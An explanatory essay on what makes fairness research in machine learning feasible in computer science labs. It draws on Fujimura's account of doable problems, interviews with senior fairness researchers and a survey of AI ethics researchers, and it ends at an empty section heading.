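# What makes fairness research feasible in computer science labs

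## What does it mean for fairness research to be doable?

Fairness research in machine learning studies how automated predictions affect different groups of people and how to make those predictions fairer. A machine learning system finds patterns in records of past cases and uses the patterns to make predictions about new ones. Lenders use such predictions to assess credit, employers to evaluate job candidates, and hospitals to decide who gets which treatment. If the past cases contain discrimination, the system can learn to repeat it, and the people affected may never notice. The field has had its own conference, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, since 2018.

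Computer science labs can do some fairness research easily and some hardly at all. Much of the difference is practical and depends on who works in the lab, what data they can get, who will fund the work and who will publish it. Sociologists of science call a problem "doable" when a particular lab can carry it through with the people, resources and outside support it can assemble, so the same problem may be doable in one lab but not in another.

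### Two projects on the same loans

Computational fairness work defines, measures or reduces unfairness with data, metrics and algorithms. Socially oriented fairness work goes beyond data and studies unfairness with affected people, social scientists or institutions. Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024), in *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe a tension between computer scientists who defend mathematical rigour and critics who doubt that computation alone can deal with discrimination in an unequal society. They also warn that the boundary between the two kinds of work blurs. Computer scientists did some of the work that first exposed algorithmic discrimination, and some have since criticised their own field's methods. Many projects combine both kinds of work. For example, a team may build software that explains a model's decisions and then check with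 people whether they understand the explanations.

An invented example shows how differently the two kinds of work fall on a lab. A fairness metric is a number that compares how a model treats different groups, and one of the simplest is the difference in selection rates:

P(approved | group A) − P(approved | group B)

Here P(approved | group A) is the share of applicants in group A whom the lender approves. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and the lender approves 60 of the men and 45 of the women. The difference is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. A value of zero would mean the lender approves men and women at the same rate.

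A researcher can close that gap in an afternoon. Suppose the model gives each applicant a score and the lender approves everyone above a threshold. The researcher can lower the women's threshold until the 15 highest-scoring of the 55 refused women pass, which brings the difference to zero. If the lender can afford only the original 105 loans, the researcher can also raise the men's threshold and approve 53 men and 52 women, which leaves a gap of one percentage point. A lawyer would need to determine whether a lender may lawfully use different thresholds for men and women, but the calculation works either way.

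Now suppose the researcher wants to find out what the refused applicants would consider a fair process. The researcher doesn't have their names, so the lender has to agree to pass on an invitation. An ethics committee has to approve the study. Someone who knows how to interview people about a humiliating experience then has to find participants, meet them, transcribe the recordings and interpret them, which takes months. The answers may concern things that no choice of threshold would change, such as a mistake in a credit file, a refusal letter that gave no reason, or the lack of anyone to appeal to.

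### What the metric leaves out

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) made a serious argument for the slower project in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They blamed abstraction, the habit of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else, which computer scientists learn in their first course. They argued that fairness belongs to whole social systems, such as courts or labour markets, and that a model is only one component of such a system, so calling the model fair by itself is a category error.

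Selbst and colleagues' main example is the risk score that American courts use before a trial to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear at a hearing. A judge then releases the defendant, sets bail or orders detention, and that decision is what people call fair or unfair. Selbst and colleagues list five mistakes, which they call traps, that researchers make when they abstract away the court.

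A researcher falls into the framing trap by modelling too little of the system. For example, a developer might promise that racial disparity will stay below a certain percentage if the court uses the recommended thresholds for low, medium and high risk. But judges follow the recommendations only some of the time, and if they depart from them more readily for some defendants than for others, the promise may not hold.

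The portability trap is reusing a method in a setting where its assumptions do not hold. Computer scientists value code that works anywhere, so they may use the same algorithm to predict loan defaults, bad hires and repeat offences. Selbst and colleagues think that an algorithm that is fair in one court district is often not fair even in another court district.

The formalism trap is mistaking a formula for the concept of fairness. US employment regulators have a guideline, the 80 per cent rule, that compares the selection rates of two groups. Had the 200 loan applicants been applying for jobs, the women's rate would have been 75 per cent of the men's, and the employer would have failed the test. But failing the test does not settle the legal case. The employer can reply that its selection method is job-related and necessary to the business, and the other side can answer that the employer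 refused an equally effective method that discriminates less. Formulas also conflict with one another. When the news organisation ProPublica showed that a risk score called COMPAS had unequal error rates across groups, the company behind it answered that the score was equally accurate across groups, and mathematics alone cannot determine which comparison matters more.

The ripple effect trap is a failure to foresee how people will change once the tool is in use. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion by a private company. At sentencing, a dangerousness score may lead them to neglect aims that nobody has quantified, such as rehabilitation. Finally, researchers fall into the solutionism trap when they start from the technology and never ask whether to build it. A court that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release defendants charged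 with nonviolent crimes by default, without any tool.

Selbst and colleagues would keep the mathematics, but they advise researchers to ask first whether a technical tool is appropriate, and then to draw the boundary of the system around at least one social element as well as a technical one. They suggest running pilot studies to see how judges respond, and working with social scientists, advocacy organisations and the people the tool affects. They concede that modelling every social circumstance is impossible and that some researchers have no access to experts on courts or hiring, but say those researchers should at least state the limits of their results. Their argument is conceptual, and they support their assertion that almost all papers proposing fairness definitions draw the system narrowly with examples but no count.

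A researcher can accept all of these criticisms and still spend the afternoon working on the threshold. Almost all the proposed remedies require time, contacts or skills that a computer science lab may lack. Fahimi and colleagues suggest that the gap between computational research and its critics comes partly from these practical limits and partly from a disagreement about knowledge. They draw on an earlier study of cancer laboratories to make this argument.

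### Fujimura's account of doable problems

In the 1980s the sociologist Joan Fujimura interviewed cancer researchers in the United States and observed them in university and company laboratories. Her 1987 article *Constructing 'Do-Able' Problems in Cancer Research* is about how scientists arrive at problems they can finish. Technical feasibility was only part of her answer. Her central claim, quoted in Sorgner's *Constructing ‘Doable’ Dissertations in Collaborative Research* (2022), is that problems are "more or less doable depending on how difficult it is" to make the different levels of scientific work fit together.

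Fujimura distinguished three levels of research work that must align for a problem to be doable, however good the idea. The experiment is the set of tasks that answers the question, such as preparing and analysing DNA in a cancer lab, or training a model and comparing its outputs in a fairness project. The laboratory is where those tasks happen, with its staff, equipment, budget and routines. The social world consists of the outside groups the lab depends on, such as its research community, funders, partner companies and regulators. Alignment means that the lab can supply what the experiment needs and that outside groups will support the work.

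Aligning them takes work that rarely appears in a published paper. Sociologists call it articulation work, meaning the planning, coordinating, fundraising and adjusting that make production work possible. Production work is the research itself, such as designing an experiment, training a model or analysing results. Fujimura's 1988 follow-up paper, *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, lists what scientists have to bring together for a single experiment: funds, space, staff, skills, technologies, materials and an audience for the results. A constraint is any condition that increases the articulation work a problem needs or makes the problem impossible, and a facilitator is a condition that reduces that work.

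Sorgner retells one of Fujimura's cases, in which a doctoral student was a year from graduating when another group solved his problem and published the solution. He still had the apparatus and skills for the work, but a dissertation has to be original, so an event in the social world had made the problem undoable as a dissertation. Because graduating later might have looked to a hiring committee like a personal failure, he reorganised his experiments around a secondary problem and finished on time. Having a second problem available was lucky, but it may not have been only luck, since Sorgner cites earlier research in which supervisors assigned students back-up problems in case the first choice failed.

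Other problems have instead become more doable. Molecular biologists often need to separate pieces of DNA by size. For a long time they had to use a centrifuge, and Fujimura reports that this took "golden hands", so few researchers attempted experiments that depended on it. Experiments that needed the separation became more common after suppliers began to sell standard equipment for electrophoresis, in which an electric current pulls DNA through a gel and the shorter pieces travel further.

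Sequencing, or reading the order of the chemical units in DNA, has a similar history. When he accepted a Nobel Prize, Walter Gilbert, who co-invented one of the methods, described giving a gene to Gregor Sutcliffe, a student with no sequencing experience. Sutcliffe worked out about 1,000 units in seven months. He completed his thesis by spending another six months on the rest of the plasmid, the small piece of bacterial DNA that carried the gene. By 1986 automated machines were in use, and Fujimura remarked that they routinely performed tasks that had once counted as thesis problems.

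Standardised techniques make research more doable because somebody else has already done the trial and error. A lab that adopts one spends less on training and supervision and can run more experiments on the same budget. For example, one group in Fujimura's study received so many requests for its DNA probes (pieces of DNA that locate a particular gene) that a technician did nothing but make and send them. The group eventually passed its stocks to a national repository, where any researcher could order the probes for little more than the postage.

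Fujimura identified two further conditions inside the lab that make research more doable, spare resources and a clear division of labour. A lab with some spare time, money, staff and equipment can absorb a failed run or a late delivery without renegotiating the whole project. When the division of labour is clear, people don't have to keep settling who does what, when and how. Uncertainty makes research less doable because researchers who cannot plan have to coordinate as they go.

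The 1988 paper extends the account from single labs to a field. Biologists who believed that certain normal genes could turn into cancer genes, or oncogenes, tried to get colleagues to take up the idea by proposing problems that the new DNA techniques could tackle, that labs were already equipped for or could cheaply become equipped for, and that would satisfy important audiences. Those conditions correspond to the experiment, the laboratory and the social world. The US National Institutes of Health funded 54 oncogene projects with $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 with $103.2 million in 1987. Some of that growth may be relabelling, because the agency created the category only in 1983. But Fujimura found the same shift in journals and in hiring, and judged that by 1984 researchers were joining primarily because so many others had.

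In Fujimura's account, a technique becomes standard when people make their tacit knowledge, the know-how they have without stating it, explicit and routine. This involves deleting the contexts in which the technique arose. That loss seems bearable for a DNA gel, but it is a problem for fairness research if Selbst and colleagues are right that fairness depends on context. The difference in selection rates needs only two groups and a list of decisions, so a lab can apply it to a lender, an employer and a court without learning much about any of them. This makes the metric a good facilitator, but reusing it across contexts in this way is the portability trap that Selbst and colleagues warn against.

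### A doctoral student's user study

Fahimi and colleagues illustrate the three levels with an imagined doctoral student in a computer science lab. The student has developed a way of explaining a model's decisions and wants to test it on people, with help from a senior researcher elsewhere who specialises in user studies. As in the earlier example, we can suppose the explanations are for people a lender has refused.

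At the level of the experiment, the student designs the study, writes the questions, runs the sessions and analyses the answers. The lab has to provide, or let the student find, a course in user research, recording equipment, transcription software, a supervisor's time and a way to reach participants. In the social world, it helps that other computer scientists recognise the student's chosen explanation technique and accept user studies as a valid way to judge explanations. The project also connects with work in psychology and the social sciences, and with civil society groups' worries about opaque algorithms. With all of this in place, the study is doable, although the student may have spent more hours on arrangements than on research.

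Any one of these arrangements can fail. The university may not offer the course that semester, or participants may drop out halfway. The student also has to write a proposal good enough to persuade the supervisor, and keep corresponding with the senior researcher. If the supervisor is short of time, or the senior researcher no longer sees the point, the student has much more articulation work to do. And if the student's research community did not count user studies as evidence, the project could not succeed as a computer science dissertation, however well it was organised inside the lab.

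A plan can also fail because of timing, even when everything it needs exists. Sorgner draws on Jackson and colleagues, who observed in 2011 that in large scientific collaborations, organisations, equipment, the things under study and researchers' own lives all follow different rhythms. An ethics committee may meet after the conference deadline, or a student's funding may run out before a lender signs an agreement. Sorgner's own evidence comes from 15 interviews with particle physicists, whose experiments involve thousands of people, so it applies only loosely to a small computing lab. But her finding that alignment continues throughout a doctorate, not just until the student chooses a topic, probably applies there too.

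When researchers meet an obstacle, they usually adapt their method or plan to local conditions so that the work can continue. Sociologists call this tinkering, and Knorr (1979), in *Tinkering toward success*, made it the starting point for a theory of scientific practice. Fahimi and colleagues' student might shift the timetable around a busy supervisor, or send video updates in place of meetings. These changes leave the research question intact, but others alter it. A student who cannot reach people who were refused loans, and recruits undergraduates instead, will still have a user study to report, but it will be about how undergraduates read an explanation of somebody else's refusal.

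### When outside groups disagree

The theory is weakest on the social world. Fahimi and colleagues, who used it to interpret interviews with senior fairness researchers, object that it covers how a lab aligns itself with outside groups but much less of what happens when those groups disagree or differ in power. In the loan project, the bank may want a number to show its regulator, while the regulator has not decided which number it will accept. Conference reviewers want a new method, and an association of borrowers wants somebody to hear appeals. No single experiment will satisfy them all, and the three levels give the lab no way to decide whom to satisfy first.

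The objection is a little unfair to Fujimura's 1988 paper, which discusses rival groups at length. She describes how molecular biologists and tumour virologists persuaded researchers who had long studied cancer in other ways to accept their definition of it as a disease of DNA. They did this largely by offering those researchers tools that helped with careers and grants as well as with cancer. It is hard to see an equivalent for the bank and the borrowers, because they disagree about what the bank owes people, and a better technique would not settle that. Hannah Grankvist's thesis, *Making Doable Problems within Controversial Science* (2011), applies the idea of doability to a more contested field. She interviewed gene transfer scientists and people from regulatory agencies and advisory boards in Sweden and the United States.

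When outside groups want different things, the lab is likely to align with those whose cooperation it needs. The bank holds the data and can end the project by withdrawing. The refused applicants can't end it, because the threshold calculation uses their scores but doesn't require their consent. Selbst and colleagues saw the same danger from the designers' side, where some groups are considered relevant only because they already know the researchers, while the people subject to a technology usually have little voice. A lab can therefore align all three levels, finish the work and publish it without speaking to anyone the bank turned down.

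## What do senior fairness researchers say helps and hinders them?

Fahimi and colleagues interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe to learn what practical limits hold back socially oriented fairness work. They took up the question partly because several of them had worked in NoBIAS, an EU-funded network that trained doctoral students in interdisciplinary research on biased AI, and had noticed that computer science dominated the network's output.

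### Ten interviews from one network

Fahimi and colleagues picked 20 people from the network's directory and e-mailed them over five months. Eleven agreed to take part and ten gave an interview. All ten had a doctorate in computer science, had led at least one research project and were working on fairness to some degree. Seven were full professors, one was an associate professor and two were senior researchers. Four worked in Germany, two in the United Kingdom, and one each in Belgium, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands. Two were women. Fahimi and colleagues call them R1 to R10 to protect their identities.

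The interviews took place by video during 2022 and lasted 60 to 90 minutes each. The interviewers asked people to tell stories about their own work on fairness, a format that leaves time for reflection and detail. They then coded the transcripts inductively, labelling passages by what people had said rather than by a scheme fixed in advance. They merged, renamed and discussed the hundreds of resulting labels over many rounds until they had a smaller set of categories.

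Fahimi and colleagues also analysed 450 conference and workshop papers that the ten researchers published between 2009 and 2023, to describe the group's background. Most appeared at computer science conferences, including the main ones for data mining and web research. The papers covered subjects such as online social networks, semantics, sentiment analysis and eye tracking. Some of the ten said that fairness was not their main field. Because the analysis was not limited to fairness papers, it shows the researchers' discipline but not where they submit their fairness work.

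### Colleagues, partners and regulators

Until about 2015, most computer scientists did not regard fairness as a research topic. R8, a professor in Italy, recalled that colleagues wanted efficient algorithms that could handle more data. When R1, a senior researcher in Germany, searched the web for "fair analytics", the only result was an analytics job fair. R7, a professor in the Netherlands, spent several difficult years persuading other researchers that the problem mattered. They eventually agreed, and R7 said that the early mismatch "does not hurt anymore". By 2024, R9's first fairness paper had more than 1,000 citations, and an early one by R8 had more than 4,000. However, the interviews cover only people who are now senior in the field, so they leave out anyone who gave up on fairness before 2015 because colleagues weren't interested.

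Fairness researchers also need data about people, and often get it from a partner outside the university. The interviewees most often mentioned banks, credit agencies and insurers, and some worked with hospitals, police forces or public broadcasters. A partner may also provide funding, a model to test and a practical use for the results. Interviewees valued this kind of work highly. R8 was proud of one current project because it was "a real project", unlike theoretical work in the lab. R2, a senior researcher in Greece, said that over their career ethics had gone from an afterthought in this kind of research to the first thing to consider.

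But partners also limited what the researchers could ask. R8's team worked with a bank on a fair credit-scoring model. The team could have built several models that predicted default within different periods, such as six months or a year, and let each user choose a suitable one. It had to drop the idea because building and maintaining them all would have exceeded the bank's budget. R7 worked with an insurance company on risk models. As far as he could tell, the company did not consider its existing models unfair. It wanted to be ready for possible legislation and to influence the discussion beforehand. Such an insurer has much more reason to pay for a fairness metric than for interviews with the customers it charges more.

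In 2022 the EU was still debating its AI Act, and most of the interviewees expected regulation to help them. R1 wanted standards that would give everyone common ground. R8 wanted bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization to audit AI development. He also suggested compensating people harmed by AI systems and giving them a way to report their cases. He had seen companies ignore privacy in a similar way until the law required them to care. At the time, however, the interviewees mostly dealt with regulators indirectly, through partners worried about future rules.

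Fahimi and colleagues interpret the wish for standards as a wish for guidance on how to make fairness doable. Without agreed metrics or benchmarks, a lab has to work out a new solution with each partner, which adds articulation work. However, they also suggest that fairness may be a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for different groups to cooperate on while each understands it differently. A standard that fixed one meaning could make it harder for computer scientists to work with groups that hold another. This objection has some merit, but a lab that has to deliver a model to a bank in three years still needs a definition of fairness, and without a standard the bank may supply it.

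### Keeping the lab running

Inside the lab, the interviewees spent much of their time winning projects, dividing up the work and finding the next source of money. R5, a professor in Germany, said that projects were "just a funding tool", and her fairness projects also provided secure jobs. R6, a professor in the United Kingdom, valued his partly because they secured his students' future positions in research. Fahimi and colleagues add that the interviewees did care about the research. But the head of a lab also has to keep people employed between grants.

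This affects who works on fairness. R4, another professor in Germany, described sitting down with people who were on a project only because they were already there and needed work. Lab heads sometimes redefined the work to suit these people's skills. R4 was also concerned about diversity, since a common proposal for reducing bias in AI is to have more diverse teams build it. A lab head who has to use a new grant to extend existing contracts can't use that money to diversify the team or hire a sociologist. A lab of programmers is therefore likely to propose projects that programmers can do.

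Most projects lasted three to five years, and towards the end researchers concentrated on whatever they had promised the funder. Some researchers tried to include user studies but were dissatisfied with how little contact they had with users. R2 thought this was typical of research projects, which rarely get as far as having real end users try the software. That remark supports the argument about time, but it also suggests that the problem is not specific to fairness research. Computer science projects in general may run out of time before they reach users.

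Publications took up much of the remaining time. R6 said that researchers typically write a first paper on a new idea and then use it to get funding, so a lab needs early results before it can pay for the work. Fahimi and colleagues describe such a paper as a first proof that the problem is doable. A metric can provide that proof much sooner than interviews can. Researchers also had to keep up with everyone else's papers. R2 said that fairness had become a "hype topic" with more publications than anyone could read, and R10, an associate professor in the United Kingdom, complained that many papers repeated one another. R7 thought that people were joining the field to publish rather than to do something useful. R5 accepted that she had to be productive but would have liked more time to think about what the research was for.

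### Why datasets and metrics travel well

The production work began informally. Early contributors trained a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, on a biased dataset to see what happened. If they found subgroups in the data who had suffered discrimination, they could show the results to sceptical colleagues. A dataset was good evidence because computer scientists already knew how to examine one. It also let researchers present discrimination as a technical problem, the kind the community rewarded.

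Researchers later defined many fairness metrics and methods for reducing bias, and collected them in software toolkits. Fahimi and colleagues argue that these made cooperation easier because people could store and share them and compare the results. A partner company can ask a lab to add a particular metric to its system, and later use the number to show a regulator that it complies with a standard. The computer scientists, the company and the regulator can all use the same number without agreeing on what fairness is. In Fujimura's terms, the metric helps align the experiment with the social world.

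An interview with a refused loan applicant is much harder to pass around in this way, because someone has to interpret it and a company cannot easily build it into a scoring system. Fahimi and colleagues warn that the convenience of metrics may lead people to think that only what a metric captures can be fair or unfair. They infer this from their interviews and earlier literature, and did not measure how their interviewees' ideas of fairness had changed.

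### Short ethnographies and stand-in users

Several interviewees wanted to know more about the people who would use their systems or be subject to them. The interviewees reached users mostly through civil society groups. R2, for example, worked on a project with organisations that represented disabled users of a product. "User" usually meant a person subject to a model, but sometimes it meant an employee of a partner company who would consult the model when making decisions. In a lending project, a lab could therefore involve "users" by talking only to loan officers, without meeting any applicants.

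Two interviewees described adapting social science methods to fit their labs. R7 had his doctoral students carry out what he called "short ethnographic studies" at partner organisations. The students stayed for several days and had no formal training in the method. Ethnographers normally stay long enough to become familiar with a place, reflect systematically on their own part in it, write detailed descriptions and move between theory and observation.

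The short visits required no training course and didn't take months out of a doctorate, as a full ethnography would have. The lab probably didn't have to negotiate access separately either, because the organisations were already partners. Even a few days on site could teach a student things that the dataset doesn't contain, such as which fields staff leave blank or when they ignore a score. But employees may behave differently in front of a visitor they have just met, and an untrained student may not recognise which of their own assumptions shaped the notes. A few days is also too short to see how work changes over a year. Fahimi and colleagues do not report what the students found or whether it changed any model, so it is hard to say how useful the visits were.

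R1 planned a qualitative study of how users perceived an algorithmic system that he and his colleagues were designing. He asked colleagues to stand in for the intended users, which removed nearly all the articulation work of deciding whom to sample, contacting them and arranging interviews. Colleagues can notice a confusing screen or an explanation that makes no sense, but they know how such systems work, and the system will not decide anything about their lives. The substitution therefore changed the research question, much as replacing refused loan applicants with undergraduates would.

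Fahimi and colleagues present the two cases as ordinary tinkering, not misconduct. A rough look at users may be better than none. The main danger is in how researchers later describe the work. If they call a few days on site ethnography, or answers from colleagues a user study, readers may conclude that the lab has done the socially oriented part of the project and that nobody needs to do it again.

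### The case for sticking to statistics

R9, a professor in Belgium and one of the field's early contributors, did not think computer scientists should do more of this work. He thought fairness research should focus on the accuracy of models, especially on the distorted picture of the world in the data. In his view, a computer science lab exists to answer fundamental computational and statistical questions, not political ones. Fahimi and colleagues understand him to mean that computer science should be more independent of political actors and socially oriented research.

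There is a good case for R9's position. Suppose a bank's records wrongly list some women's repaid loans as defaults. A model trained on those records will underestimate women's creditworthiness. Correcting the error makes the model more accurate and fairer, and nobody has to settle a dispute about justice first. Computer scientists have the skills to find such errors, but no special authority to decide how a society should distribute credit. The position also gives the lab a clear division of labour, which Fujimura identified as one of the conditions that make research doable.

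Statistical methods are less helpful when the records are correct. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) gives the example of lenders who use income and employment to decide who gets credit. These criteria look neutral, but they can count as discriminatory where some groups find it much harder to get well-paid jobs. A statistician can measure the resulting gap precisely and still not know how much of it the lender ought to remove. Narayanan argues that this is inevitably a question of values, and calls the hope of keeping politics out of fairness "a mirage". Even the search for errors can involve judgement, because a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so researchers have to make assumptions about them.

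R9 could reply that others should make those choices and the lab should then implement them, which is reasonable if others are actually making them. But the insurer in R7's project was waiting for legislators while hoping to influence them. The researchers had to build something in the meantime, so a lab that leaves the political question to others may in practice be leaving it to its partner.

### Does organisation explain the gap?

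Fahimi and colleagues blame organisation for only part of the gap between computational research and its critics. Their best evidence comes from four researchers (R4, R5, R8 and R10) who hoped that fairness research would become more open to social perspectives. R5 thought that computer scientists should stop treating fairness as "just another machine learning problem" and ask more basic questions, for example about datasets that record only two genders. R10 had taken steps to work with social scientists, and said that such collaborations did not happen unless a researcher negotiated for them. If disciplinary belief fully explained the gap, researchers with these views should have had little trouble acting on them.

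Ten interviews can show that obstacles exist, because that takes only a few credible cases, and the interviewees described several obstacles in detail. It is much harder to show how common the obstacles are, or how much they matter compared with belief. The paper seldom reports how many of the ten had a particular problem, and it often illustrates a finding with one person's words. It also has no comparison group. Interviews with labs that had completed substantial socially oriented projects might have shown whether those labs had more time and money, or just wanted the work more.

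The choice of network matters too. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the network's official report on its first two years, lists Fahimi and two of the co-authors, Mayra Russo and Kristen Scott, among its early-stage researchers. Most of the interviewees were collaborators in the same project. Shared membership probably made people readier to talk and helped the interviewers understand them. But the interviewees also knew that they were speaking to colleagues from a project that promoted interdisciplinary work, which would make it easier to say they lacked time for user studies than to say they didn't think much of them.

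A doctoral student has to accept the length of a project and the people in the lab, but professors write the proposals and choose whom to hire. When a professor says there was no time for a user study, part of the reason may be that the professor did not put one in the proposal. The constraint is still real, since funders and reviewers also influence what goes into a proposal. But some of what the interviewees describe as conditions of the lab may be the result of their own earlier priorities.

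Narayanan, a computer scientist, offers a different explanation. He co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, found the experience disillusioning and moved on to other subjects. He thinks computer scientists are drawn to fairness because it lets them set aside the social context and formulate "a clean, tractable technical problem". If so, they do computational work because they like it, not because circumstances prevent them from doing anything else. He admits that he is generalising, and he relies on his own experience and published work, not interviews. He also thinks organisations played a part, because companies found talk of fairness less threatening than demands for systemic reform.

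If organisation is the main obstacle, labs that get time, money and social scientists should do noticeably more socially oriented work, whereas if Narayanan is right about preferences, they should spend much of the extra money on better metrics. NoBIAS was a partial test of these predictions. It trained 15 doctoral students from computer science, law and social science, brought them together at summer schools and connected each to a partner organisation, according to CORDIS's *Fairness awareness training helps researchers reduce AI bias*. Fahimi and colleagues found that computer science still dominated the results.

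This seems to support Narayanan, but only weakly, because the network's aims would probably have led it to produce many tools whatever its members preferred. Its official report divides the research into bias in data, in algorithms and in results, which are the stages of a technical pipeline, and says that the training should be "well-aligned with business value creation". Its coordinator, the computer scientist Wolfgang Nejdl, said the benefit of mixing disciplines was that a computer science student could learn from law or social science and then invent a new tool or method. The mixture did have some effect on the technical work. The project manager, Gourab Kumar Patro, said that a researcher working on the law had found a way for colleagues to collect racial data lawfully, provided they used them only to reduce bias in the algorithm and never to select people.

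Researchers' preferences are also hard to separate in principle from how labs are organised. A lab has many programmers and few interviewers because computer science departments train and hire programmers, and they do so because of what the discipline regards as good work. Fahimi and colleagues point out that the focus on datasets and accuracy, which R9 defends as a principle, also won over a dismissive research community. The interviews show convincingly that practical obstacles stopped some willing researchers, but they cannot establish that most computer scientists would do socially oriented work without those obstacles, and R9 apparently would not.

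Fahimi and colleagues acknowledge several of these weaknesses. They say their small group limits how far the findings apply to computer science labs in general, and that they did not ask social scientists about the same collaborations. They also warn that interviews capture "retrospective rationalizations", reasons people construct afterwards for what they did. For example, a professor who was never very interested in a user study may sincerely remember having been too busy. Interviewees may also leave out routines that seem too ordinary to mention. Fahimi and colleagues therefore recommend observing labs directly, surveying a larger and more diverse group, and asking researchers to respond to hypothetical situations.

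To address these problems, they suggest writing user studies into funding proposals, so that the budget and timetable allow for them, and giving experts from outside computer science a larger role in projects. They also want universities to reconsider what counts as a successful publication. They are reluctant to ask individual researchers to do more, because that would give already overburdened people more articulation work. They also see a risk that, if computer science labs learn to do socially oriented work themselves, their richer discipline will absorb the methods of social science and keep most of the money and influence.

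### Since the interviews

When the interviews took place, Fahimi was already observing fairness work at a credit-scoring company, where she did fieldwork from October 2021 to January 2023, according to *Miriam Fahimi*, a fellowship report from the Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS) in Bochum. The company had removed gender from its data in 2016, but both its staff and Fahimi still found it hard to say how gender related to the scores. In *Friction in explainable AI. Materialities of value in algorithmic credit scoring*, Fahimi and Kinder-Kurlanda (2024) followed a credit agency that wanted to be more transparent without giving up its trade secrets. The agency designed a public tool to explain its scoring, and the researchers concluded that such technical fixes settle these conflicts only for a time. Both pieces of research concern companies, but they matter to academic labs because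 credit agencies are among the partners that fairness researchers rely on, and a partner that does not understand how gender affects its own scores cannot explain it to a lab.

The regulation that the interviewees were waiting for has also begun to arrive. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and Xenidis and Fahimi (2025) explain in *Standardising Equality in the Algorithmic Society?* that it relies heavily on technical standards to help companies comply. The EU has long used such standards for product safety, but this is the first time it has used them for fundamental rights, including the right to equality. Xenidis and Fahimi now lead a working group that studies how the experts in EU standards bodies turn ideas such as bias and fairness into measurable norms (CAIS, *Standardising Justice in the Algorithmic Society*). R1 and R8 had hoped that standards would make their work easier. It is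 not yet known whether they have, and Fahimi's publication list at Paderborn University, which runs to 2025, includes no second round of interviews.

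## How far do time, money and funders decide what gets done?

Ten interviews cannot show how common an obstacle is. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed a larger group, 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17 of them, about what stops them from doing research with human participants. They counted interviews, surveys, experiments and fieldwork as such research, but not the reuse of datasets that people had produced earlier. Such research overlaps with socially oriented fairness work but is broader. It also includes, for example, a laboratory experiment on how far people trust a chatbot.

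### What 93 researchers reported

Respondents rated how severely each barrier on a list had affected their ability to do this research, from 1 (not impactful) to 5 (highly impactful). Bo and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 4, so 2 is the midpoint. Only lack of time (2.6) and lack of funding (2.3) averaged above it. Lack of participants averaged 1.8 and lack of collaborators 1.7. Respondents gave lower ratings to uncertainty about how to run such a study (1.6), a preference for leaving it to other disciplines (1.3) and doubts about its usefulness (1.2).

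Narayanan suggested that computer scientists do technical work mainly because they like it, but in these ratings the respondents blamed resources more than their own preferences. It is easier, though, to admit to being busy than to being uninterested, in surveys as well as interviews. The question was also marked "if applicable", so people who had never considered working with participants may have skipped it.

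Bo and colleagues divided the respondents by their main area of research. The groups were 32 technical researchers, who train, test or analyse models; 26 sociotechnical researchers, including people doing empirical work on fairness; 25 researchers in governance; and 10 in philosophy or ethical theory. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they lacked time, money or participants, but they did differ on skills and procedures. Technical researchers rated uncertainty about methods at 1.9, against 0.87 for sociotechnical researchers, and the difficulty of complying with ethics rules at 1.6, against 0.67. University ethics committees are unlikely to be that much stricter with technical researchers, so much of the second difference probably comes from inexperience or a lack of help with the forms.

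Respondents to the survey also rated how often they used various kinds of human research, such as qualitative studies or field studies, and how far they would incorporate each kind if they could. The second rating was higher than the first in every discipline and for every kind of study, which Bo and colleagues interpret as a gap between aspiration and practice. Sociotechnical researchers gave higher ratings than technical and governance researchers on both measures. Respondents also valued studies in real settings more than laboratory studies.

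This gap is less reliable than it looks because the two questions used different scales, "never" to "always" for the first and "definitely not" to "definitely" for the second. The second question also asked how relevant or useful a method would be, and a researcher can think interviews would definitely be useful without wanting to spend a year on them.

In a separate question, respondents rated ways of dealing with four risks, including biased AI tools that influence courts, hospitals and hiring. Some methods involved people, such as testing whether a more transparent tool makes a human judge fairer, while others did not, such as building mathematical fairness constraints into training. In Bo and colleagues' statistical model, sociotechnical researchers preferred methods involving people by 0.74 points for a serious risk that already exists. Technical researchers' preference was 0.32 points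 smaller, at about 0.42, so on average they still thought that studying people would be more useful.

The sample probably makes this kind of research look better than it is. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, which attracts people who already want to talk across disciplines. About 71 per cent of respondents worked or studied in academia, and more than 90 per cent were in North America or Europe. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they probably reached too few sceptics, and argue that the real differences between disciplines are therefore larger than they measured. That is plausible, but the same bias would exaggerate the gap between aspiration and practice, because sceptics have lower aspirations. The survey also covers much more than fairness, including research on whether AI could cause human extinction.

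### A $300,000 study and a $1,000 paper

One researcher interviewed had a complete proposal for a study that would use methods from neuroscience to examine how people interact with AI, at an estimated cost of $300,000. The researcher lost a major grant and could not do the study. Another interviewee put the cost of computational work at "less than a thousand dollars per paper".

Bo and colleagues use this contrast to argue that funders should budget more for human research. But the two figures are estimates from different people about very different projects, so the ratio of 300 to 1 does not describe a typical lab. Neuroscience is an expensive way to study people, and a doctoral student could interview 15 refused loan applicants for a small fraction of the higher figure. The lower figure almost certainly leaves out salaries. A fairer comparison would include a student's wages in both projects,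 and the difference would then depend mostly on how long each project takes.

Interviewees described why research with people can be slow. One recalled a colleague who ran large studies with human participants but wanted to return to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, because a benchmark paper takes a few months "and then it's done". A student who needed participants with very specific qualifications had to recruit several times after scammers responded. Health researchers had trouble reaching doctors and patients. Another interviewee said that fieldwork depends on building partnerships and can take ten times as long, even for a smaller study. Waiting for ethics approval can also interrupt a project that was going well.

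Some of these problems come from inside the lab. One student's mentors opposed working with human subjects. Another student, whose adviser cared mainly about benchmark scores, planned to make the doctorate look like ordinary AI research while fitting in the topics the student thought important. Money would solve that student's problem only if it paid for a second supervisor, which Bo and colleagues recommend. Two interviewees, however, said their labs supported them adequately.

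### Skills and awareness

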